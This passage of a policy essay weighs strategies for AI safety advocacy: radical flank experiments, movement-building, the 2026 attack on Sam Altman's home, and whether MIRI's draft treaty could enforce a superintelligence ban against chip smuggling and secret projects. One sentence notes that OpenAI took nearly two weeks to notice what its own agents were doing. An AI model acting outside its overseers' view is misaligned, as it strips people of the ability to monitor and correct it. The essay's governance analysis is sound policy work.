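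A floor would remove most of the danger that a modest federal law blocks a stronger one, but also most of what the industry hoped to gain, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Companies would have less reason to accept the federal audits, and Trump, whose administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", could veto the bill.

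## Whether radical demands help or hurt moderate ones

Some advocacy groups negotiate with legislators over audits and incident reports, while others ask the same legislators to outlaw superintelligence. The demand for a ban may change how legislators see the proposed audits. When a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates, social scientists call it the radical flank effect.

Radical demands can raise support for moderate ones by contrast. A senator who has just read a proposal for 20-year prison terms may find yearly audits mild. But radical demands can also discredit moderate ones by association, since the same senator may conclude that people who worry about AI are cranks and decline to meet the next group that wants to talk about audits. A single campaign can win over some legislators and put off others, so advocates disagree about which effect is larger.

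### Levin and Akash on credibility

In his 2024 case for small wins, Trevor Levin also warned that an idea that sounds absurd can discredit the speaker's allies as well as the speaker. He argued that policymakers have little time and so judge a proposal largely by whether credible people agree on it. He thought the Overton window metaphor hid the risk of backfiring, since nobody trying to open a window accidentally closes it.

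One of Levin's examples was Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which said that governments enforcing a halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Levin regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters" as an extreme idea. Sometimes this seemed to make a milder policy look reasonable by comparison. At other times people took it as proof that "doomers" wanted crazy things, and often as a sign that they did not understand politics. Levin had no objection to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which did not call for drastic action.

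A commenter called Akash disagreed, having asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety community what annoyed them about meetings. None complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about groups that did not understand why something could not happen, such as visitors who resented a delay because they did not realise their idea needed a particular committee's approval. Akash concluded that advocates lose credibility by being uninformed, rude or unclear about what they want.

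These answers help show what makes a meeting go badly, but they are a weak test of Levin's claim. Officials who find a group too extreme may never agree to meet it, and those who do may be too polite to say so. Levin was also worried about the effect on allies, since an official could enjoy a conversation about extinction and still take the next visitor's audit bill less seriously. But Levin relied on remembered conversations too. A better test would be to give two randomly chosen groups of congressional staff the same audit bill, show one group a ban proposal first, and compare how the groups rate the bill.

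The two views are closer than they first appear. Levin replied that the more radical a proposal is, the better its advocates have to explain it, partly because radical proposals tend to be procedurally complicated. Creating an agency to license training runs, for example, is much harder than amending an existing law. The policymakers Akash described disliked visitors who ignored such difficulties. A group that brings a drafted bill, as ControlAI can, should irritate them less.

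Akash also pointed out that opponents of regulation have an incentive to make almost any rule look extreme. SB 1047 is evidence for this, since industry campaigned heavily against it even though its author called the bill "light touch". Advocates who make modest demands may therefore still be seen as extreme.

### Radical aims and radical tactics

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the most relevant experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. Each participant first read about one group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied independently. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

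In the climate experiment, the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group, out of 100, was as follows:

| First group's aim | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
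|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Complete end within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderates from 69.3 to 73.2. In the animal rights experiment, they raised it from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to roughly the 56th percentile. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

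This matters for AI because ControlAI and PauseAI combine a radical aim with lawful tactics. If the results carry over, their demand for a ban has little effect on public support for audits, but it may greatly reduce support for the groups themselves. In the animal rights experiment, wanting to end all use of animals for food cut support for the first group from 4.46 to 2.53. Radical tactics cut it by about half as much, from 3.94 to 2.99.

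Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Outside an experiment, people may hear about them weeks apart and remember only that both were "climate activists". Opponents can also try to link the groups, which the experiments did not include.

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) gets closer to real conditions. It compares survey answers from the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

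Some of that rise in support for Friends of the Earth probably had other causes. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil went up by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with a 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06 that the survey recorded. A UN climate summit took place at the same time, and the survey had no comparison group that had missed the protests. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies, so a moderate group can gain supporters without its policies becoming more popular.

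Other experiments have produced different results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested reactions among 8,001 French adults to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The study also found no evidence that a more moderate group benefited. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two smaller experiments. Moderates gained from a radical flank in the British experiment, but in the American one the only effect was that the radicals lost support.

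Real news coverage also has mixed effects. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) compared 2,573 British adults who each read one of 100 real articles about disruptive protests with 649 who read none. In the preliminary results, the articles raised support for environmental policies by 3% but lowered the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists by 5%.

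Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI campaigns. The nearest is a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a protest research group. It measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. They were least willing after reading about human extinction, scoring 14 out of 100. This is a warning for groups that want to recruit the public by talking about extinction, but the trial did not test whether their demands help or hurt those of other groups. All these studies also measured ordinary people's opinions, whereas Levin was worried about policymakers.

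### Whether to build a popular movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that safety groups should not try to build a popular movement, because they could not steer it. People join a movement for a simple demand and measure success by it, but useful AI policy changes as the technology does. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could judge progress by counting road deaths. There is no such measure for extinction risk, so Leicht expects more familiar causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies, to take over the movement.

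One reader answered that populist movements often survive a change of demands, citing the Brexit coalition, which reassembled after Britain left the EU. PauseAI also managed to drop GPT-4 from its main demand, though it is a small group that controls its message tightly. The reader conceded that expanding goals seldom produce good policy.

Leicht also fears that a movement would use up credibility that safety advocates already have. He thinks public opposition helped defeat the federal moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety groups had spent months organising it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial. ControlAI's publicity shows how such a charge might arise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on the group's own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while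 a single video made with a creator it paid received 1.6 million. A legislator who learned that a non-profit had paid for the video behind a wave of letters might discount them, even if every writer was sincere.

Contrast also depends on people being able to tell radicals from moderates, which is harder if both have the same funders. Leicht recommends narrow groups such as Encode, which has built support around young people's concerns. But the Future of Life Institute helps fund Encode and, according to Fortune, is also PauseAI's largest single funder, so an opponent could easily link the two groups.

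The essay outraged John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for a general audience. He thought it told ordinary people that they had no right to an opinion on their own survival. Leicht replied that he welcomed public engagement and objected only to groups cultivating it as a strategy. He added that if Sherman was right that people already cared, nobody needed to build a movement.

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the political left at the advocacy group Humans First, has a more practical objection. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the law. If the safety community stays out of politics, he says, "its concerns will be left out". Safety advocates cannot match the industry's money, so he wants them to ally with people who are angry about jobs,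 surveillance, children's safety and data centres. He sees all of these issues as symptoms of a few unaccountable executives and investors having too much power.

Turnout supports McCoy's view of which issues mobilise people. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, while hundreds attended a planning meeting about one data centre in Howell Township, Michigan. The voters who rejected data centres in November also became a political force without waiting for safety groups to organise them, so it is less useful to ask whether such a movement should exist.

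But McCoy's plan does not remove the danger of capture. A coalition that won a data centre moratorium and new rules for children's chatbots could stop campaigning, leaving companies free to develop superintelligence elsewhere. A safety group would need to get its own clause, such as a requirement for outside audits of frontier models, into the coalition's bill before giving its support. The group would also have to keep AI safety from becoming a cause of the left alone, which PauseAI US worries about, since many bills need Republican votes.

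### Violence

People can hold radical aims without condoning violence, and research suggests that the distinction matters. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that many studies report that radicals help moderates, but that harm is more likely when radicals use violence. Radicals can help moderates even when they are unpopular, as long as the public does not think they have crossed a moral line.

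Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Officers reportedly found a manifesto that listed the home addresses of other AI executives. He appeared in court in July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

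PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he stopped posting after he was firmly told yes.

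These links were slight, but they still caused problems for advocates. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was travelling to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but ended up answering questions about the suspect instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, urged the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

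Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises both groups, told Fortune that repeated warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause, and thought ignoring people's concerns could contribute to extremism. One attack is too little evidence to show which of them is right. Decades of warnings about climate change have not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives, which is some evidence against Weiss-Blatt's view. The comparison is imperfect, though, because few climate campaigners say that a handful of named companies may soon kill everyone.

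Violence can also harm a cause directly, not only by damaging its image. According to The AI Daily Brief, Nate Soares argued that leaders feel like cowards if they support a cause after someone has killed for it. The AI researcher David Krueger added that terrorism would give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. The attack did not stop all legislators from proposing bans, since Sanders and Sobel introduced their bills five months later, but nobody can know how many others it deterred.

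Groups can limit the damage by enforcing their own rules before anything happens. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' laboratories. The Center said that the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the risk. The Center lost someone who could speak to people outside the field. But it works with legislators on national security, and keeping him would have given opponents a quotation to use against bills it supported.

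### Dividing the work

In many movements, some groups have made radical demands while others negotiated. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights groups as more radical Black organisations became prominent in the 1960s. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The public disliked the group, but its protests drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate organisations then won policy changes.

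AI groups already split radical and moderate demands between them to some extent. When the Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar bill and asked for something milder, it could present itself as the reasonable alternative without coordinating with the bill's sponsors.

A ban campaign can also put pressure on companies, whether or not it makes moderates look more reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that audits would cost a company $1 billion and a ban would cost it $100 billion. If the company thinks a ban has a 0.1% chance of passing, the threat has an expected cost of $100 million, and the company will fight the audits. At a 2% chance, the expected cost is $2 billion, so the company would do better to accept the audits if that removed the threat. But reformers can offer this bargain only if the audits make a ban less likely, which supporters of a ban want to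 avoid.

Rogers thinks the climate movement's mix of tactics works because its groups agree on the overall goal of slowing and reversing global warming. AI groups have no equivalent shared goal. Encode and ControlAI both want to prevent a catastrophe, but only ControlAI makes a ban on superintelligence its central demand. Each side gives the industry arguments against the other when Gabriel Alfour accuses quieter groups of avoiding the subject of extinction, or when reformers tell outsiders that stopping AI is naive.

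The arrangement would fail most visibly when legislators vote on a bill. If ban campaigners urged California's legislators to reject AB 1 as too weak while companies attacked it as too strong, the bill could lose supporters on both sides. The campaigners can avoid this by supporting the bill and saying openly that they want more, which also answers Soares's complaint that modest demands can sound insincere.

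Secret coordination between radical and moderate groups would also be risky. If leaked emails showed that one group had demanded a ban only to make another's proposal for audits look mild, legislators would have reason to distrust both. Separate organisations that each ask for what they believe in avoid this risk, and the demand for a ban can still make audits look mild by comparison.

Disagreement over law-breaking has already split PauseAI from Stop AI's founders. It could also divide moderates from any group that blocks roads or offices, even peacefully, because the moderates would have to decide whether to defend, ignore or condemn it. Simpson and his co-authors suggest that moderates who publicly distance themselves might gain more from the contrast, but doing so would lose them the radicals' goodwill.

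A radical group may also become less useful to moderates as it grows. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on groups that use extreme means, argues that weak radical flanks make a movement's centre look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and confuse its message. This pattern may not hold for lawful campaigns for a ban. If it does, ControlAI could help reformers while it has around a hundred parliamentary supporters but hurt them once it has several hundred. By then, however, it might be able to pass a ban without them.

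## Whether a ban would reduce harm if it passed

If a ban on superintelligence stopped only the companies that obey the law, a foreign or secret project might still build the same system a little later and with less care. How much the ban reduced harm would depend largely on whether governments could find the computing power such projects need and stop the projects from using it.

### What enforcement would require

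MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed plan for doing this. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join later. The plan starts with chips because frontier training takes thousands of specialised ones, which are expensive and come from very few suppliers. Its unit is Nvidia's H100 chip, sixteen of which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

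| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |
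| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. People with fewer chips could therefore train small models freely, but a forbidden run would take them too long to be practical. The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

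Enforcement would then proceed in six steps:

1. Each country finds its chips. Satellites can spot the heat and power lines of large data centres. For smaller ones, officials use sales records, compulsory reporting and tips from informers.
2. Owners keep the chips in declared facilities, and each country updates a register of them at least every 90 days.
3. Inspectors watch the chip factories, so that every new chip goes to a declared facility.
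4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the work that owners have declared.
5. Governments forbid research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They interview researchers, place auditors in former AI laboratories and offer asylum to whistleblowers.
6. If a state refuses to stop, members begin with sanctions. As a last resort they may sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware.

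The first step would be easy for the largest sites and hard for the smallest. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger, so satellites would not detect them. The draft gives countries 120 days to find every group above the limit, but under its timetable they would not register the smallest until the second year.

The inspection clause has a more serious weakness. A country that suspects another of hiding a data centre can ask for a surprise inspection, but the treaty's council must agree unanimously. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. MIRI modelled the clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, a country whose request was vetoed would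 have to rely on its own spies and, if they found something, on threats. Threats might deter a small state, but they are a dangerous way for two nuclear powers to settle a dispute.

Inspectors would also need to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, such as running an existing chatbot, without learning military or commercial secrets. MIRI has developed software that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption. Another of its papers proposes tapping every wire into a data centre and sending a coded fingerprint of the traffic elsewhere. If auditors later asked for the original data, the owner could not substitute harmless data, because its fingerprint would not match.

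Verification tools are not ready for use between rival powers. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined all inspected a piece of code, then ran it on private data without revealing the data to each other. He thinks existing tools are probably good enough for commercial models, but is not confident they would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A robust system would take a few years to build. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford report he draws on, one version would need special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that engineers have barely examined many of the chip controls that policy proposals rely on.

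If superintelligence is only a year or two away, there is not that much time. The draft's fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough, and to check that they stay off. This is technically simple, but it would stop the chips from doing useful work, so governments would face pressure to make exceptions.

### Development moving abroad

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, predicted in a 2023 debate that a pause in some countries would send the least careful researchers to the others. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of that debate, also quotes her warning that illegal laboratories could stay in the countries that paused and rent computing power abroad.

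A ban in one country would probably gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But matching the leaders' current models is easier than going beyond them, so a Chinese company that caught up in six months might still be years from superintelligence. A ban also could not recall models whose weights developers had already published.

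The British bill would have even less direct effect, because its offences cover only work done or directed in the UK. Google could respond by moving Google DeepMind's research from London to California. ControlAI's draft therefore requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, hold a ministerial meeting on it in each half of the year and report to Parliament on progress. These duties would keep the subject on the government's agenda, but they could not make any other country agree to a ban.

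Control of the chip supply is a better answer to Belrose. According to MIRI, American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for their memory. A few governments could therefore deny new chips to any country that refused to join. Members would get access to shared computing for approved uses, and could arrest citizens who went abroad to do forbidden research.

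China is the hardest country to exclude in this way. It has begun to make its own AI chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. Delay would also leave more chips to track. If quarterly sales of computing power doubled every nine months, they would be 16 times as large after three years.

Belrose's objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban in one country but much weaker against an agreement that includes both the United States and China. Even that agreement would need other members. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years.

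### Work moving into secrecy

The OpenAI employee who declined to sign the 2025 statement predicted that a prohibition would lead companies or nations to develop AI in secret. MIRI accepts that some would try, and guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. It thinks this is probably too few to be a major concern, though it admits that nobody can be sure.

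Even MIRI's lower figure, 10,000 H100s, would be enough for a serious training run if one group could gather the chips. At the speeds the draft assumes, they would pass the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day and reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law, in about four months. With 500,000 H100s, a project would reach 10²⁶ in two or three days.

Gathering the missing chips would be the difficult part, because they would belong to many owners and a buyer who collected thousands would risk meeting an undercover agent. A secret project also could not advertise for staff or earn money by selling its model, and it would struggle to replace broken chips. One reader asked MIRI what would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which has money and smuggling experience, from running such a project. MIRI replied that few people know how to build frontier models, and that governments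 would try to stop those people from joining a cartel, much as they do with terrorist groups. A government hiding a project on a military base would have fewer of these problems, so secret state projects are the more serious threat.

Developers can avoid gathering chips in one place by linking many small sites over the internet. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes a model called Covenant 72B that about 20 separate participants trained together, each with eight high-end chips. It was roughly as good as a good model from 2023 or 2024. Its size and the amount of text it was trained on imply about 5 × 10²³ operations, half of MIRI's ceiling. In MIRI's simulations, this method could exceed every existing or proposed computing threshold, though only a rich and determined developer would accept the cost. The draft treats chips that work together as one group wherever they are, so such a run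 would be illegal without monitoring, but inspectors would still have to discover it.

Development is also less open now than the employee's objection assumes. Companies train and use their strongest models in private, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing. A ban would replace a few partly visible projects with fewer, smaller and completely hidden ones. These would probably be slower, but nobody outside could check their precautions.

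### Who would control the exceptions

Dean Ball, who debated Tegmark, thinks a prohibition would eventually put governments in charge of building superintelligence. FLI's 2025 statement would lift the ban once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, but Ball asks how they could know that before anyone had built it. He thinks governments would have to authorise some institution to try building it. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his conclusion that this would be "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", since governments already control armies and police.

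One possible reply is that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their ban after alignment researchers had spent years building a record of solving such problems. But they also list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions, which is close to what Ball predicted. MIRI has discussed whether officials should run a supervised project during the ban to estimate how far a secret one might have got, though it worries that this could amount to chasing "a ghost off a cliff".

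MIRI also argues that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. Two rival governments that could each veto the other's plans would at least restrain one another. This answer is reasonable while the ban lasts, but less so afterwards, when the two governments might agree to share the technology and exclude everyone else.

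Exceptions for military sites are a more immediate problem. The draft would let sensitive facilities give foreign inspectors less access and rely more on automated checks, so inspectors would have the least access where a government would be most likely to hide a project. Stop AI's permanent ban avoids Ball's objection in principle because nobody could ever lift it, but it would still need inspectors who could enter military bases.

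### Falling computing needs

Better training methods could make the thresholds ineffective even if every country kept its promises. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that the fall might be as much as 60-fold a year for developers catching up with the leaders. These developers can copy published methods and learn from the leaders' models, so their progress would probably slow if the leaders stopped.

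Limits on research are meant to slow the fall in the amount of computation needed to train a given model. MIRI's rough guess is that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of their present rate. The table shows how long it would take before a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations could be trained with 10²⁴, the draft's limit.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Research continues as now | Research slows to a third of its present rate |
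|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 12.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |

The draft lets officials lower the thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. *Keep the Future Human* proposes an international agency that could lower its limit as algorithms improve. However, Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if training eventually became possible on a laptop, governments would have to restrict ordinary computers or give up the ban, and suggested that a total stop might last a few decades at most.

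Limits on research would be harder to enforce than limits on chips. An early study cited by MIRI found that about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations it examined took less computing power to develop than 16 H100 chips provide. A researcher could do similar work without owning enough chips to be inspected. MIRI also admits that it has no precise definition of the research it wants to forbid, so under a criminal law, researchers would not know which experiments could send them to prison.

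The draft also assumes that people still do most AI research, as MIRI believed in November 2025. METR later estimated that AI had caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this is changing. If existing models can improve training methods by themselves, inspectors must monitor the use of those models as well as the training of new ones. MIRI thinks this would be much harder and perhaps impossible. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists the release of dangerous models, the spread of chips and better algorithms as the most likely ways for governments to lose the ability to restrain AI. He warns that governments may not know when it has become too late.

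### What earlier bans achieved

The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for a ban. It took effect in 1975 with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected the laboratory but had no right to inspect it, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

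Biologists had more success with the voluntary limits they agreed in 1975 at Asilomar, California, on experiments that combined DNA from different species. They ruled out some experiments, such as cloning genes from highly dangerous microbes, and required special precautions for others. Most laboratories complied, though in 1977 researchers racing to isolate the insulin gene used a bacterial carrier that officials had not yet approved. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years as the work proved safer than scientists had feared. The limits lasted only briefly and let most research continue, so they resemble a conditional pause more than a ban.

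Dozens of countries outlawed human reproductive cloning after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep. The United States has no federal ban, but no laboratory anywhere has produced a confirmed human clone. Cloning often fails in animals, and a cloned baby would bring its makers little money and no military advantage. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a related taboo when he edited the genes of twin girls. He announced it himself in 2018 because he wanted recognition, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

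Nuclear weapons are a closer match for frontier AI, because both are expensive and extremely valuable to an army. Inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and built them too.

| Restricted activity | Cost and visibility | Value to a violator | Record |
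|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Fairly cheap and easy to hide | High for some armies | A major power cheated for years |
| Risky gene experiments | Cheap, but scientists publish their results | Mainly scientific | Good, for a short period |
| Human reproductive cloning | Moderate cost; a child is hard to conceal | Low | No confirmed violation |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Expensive, with large facilities | Very high | Most countries complied, but four built weapons outside the treaty |
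| Frontier AI | Very expensive, with large data centres | Very high for both companies and armies | No ban yet |

How much people stood to gain by cheating explains these results better than how strict the law was. People complied with a voluntary code on gene experiments, whereas a superpower broke a binding treaty on weapons it wanted. The expense and visibility of a banned activity matter most when the temptation to cheat is strong, because they give other countries a chance to notice. Frontier AI is now about as visible as a nuclear programme, but each improvement in training methods makes it more like biological weapons, which a government can hide in an ordinary laboratory.

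A ban that worked only as well as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might not be good enough. The world has survived four countries building nuclear weapons outside the treaty, but MIRI believes one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would more likely cause a severe but limited disaster could consider that record a great success.

### A leaky ban or well-enforced modest rules

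Legislators may have to choose between a ban that some developers evade and weaker rules that nearly all of them obey. In an example with invented numbers, AI development has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe without new laws, and properly enforced safety standards would cut this to 15%. A ban would stop every developer working openly, but a secret project might still build superintelligence, and because it would be careless, its success would carry a 40% chance of catastrophe. Whether the ban or the standards would be safer depends on how likely the secret project is to succeed.

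If the secret project has a 20% chance of succeeding, the risk under the ban is 8% (20% × 40%), much lower than under the standards. If its chance is 50%, the risk is 20%, the same as with no law. The ban and the standards carry equal risk when the chance is 37.5%. But if the standards cut the risk to 5%, the ban would have to hold the secret project's chance below 12.5% to be safer.

People who agree with MIRI think almost any superintelligence would be catastrophic. If so, careful developers are nearly as dangerous as careless ones, and safety standards achieve little unless they stop development. Even a ban that some developers evaded would then reduce harm, as long as it made superintelligence less likely or delayed it long enough for researchers to learn how to control it. People who think good precautions usually work have more reason to worry that a ban would stop the developers who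 take them.

The example leaves out the risk that enforcing a ban could start a war. That risk is greatest if one great power bans superintelligence and then threatens another that has not. The example also leaves out fraud and other harms from existing models, which only the modest rules would reduce.

A ban is therefore most likely to prevent more harm if the United States and China both join, inspectors can monitor most of the world's AI chips, and governments act while dangerous training still needs large data centres. Without these conditions, a national ban would be worse than strict standards for the country's own developers, unless it helped bring about a treaty quickly.

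Governments can prepare for a ban before deciding whether to pass one. MIRI recommends tracking existing and new chips, developing better inspection tools and sharing information between the United States and China. The CAIS Action Fund already wants a registry of advanced chips for national security. With such a registry, inspectors enforcing a later ban could start from a list of known chips instead of spending the first months searching for them.
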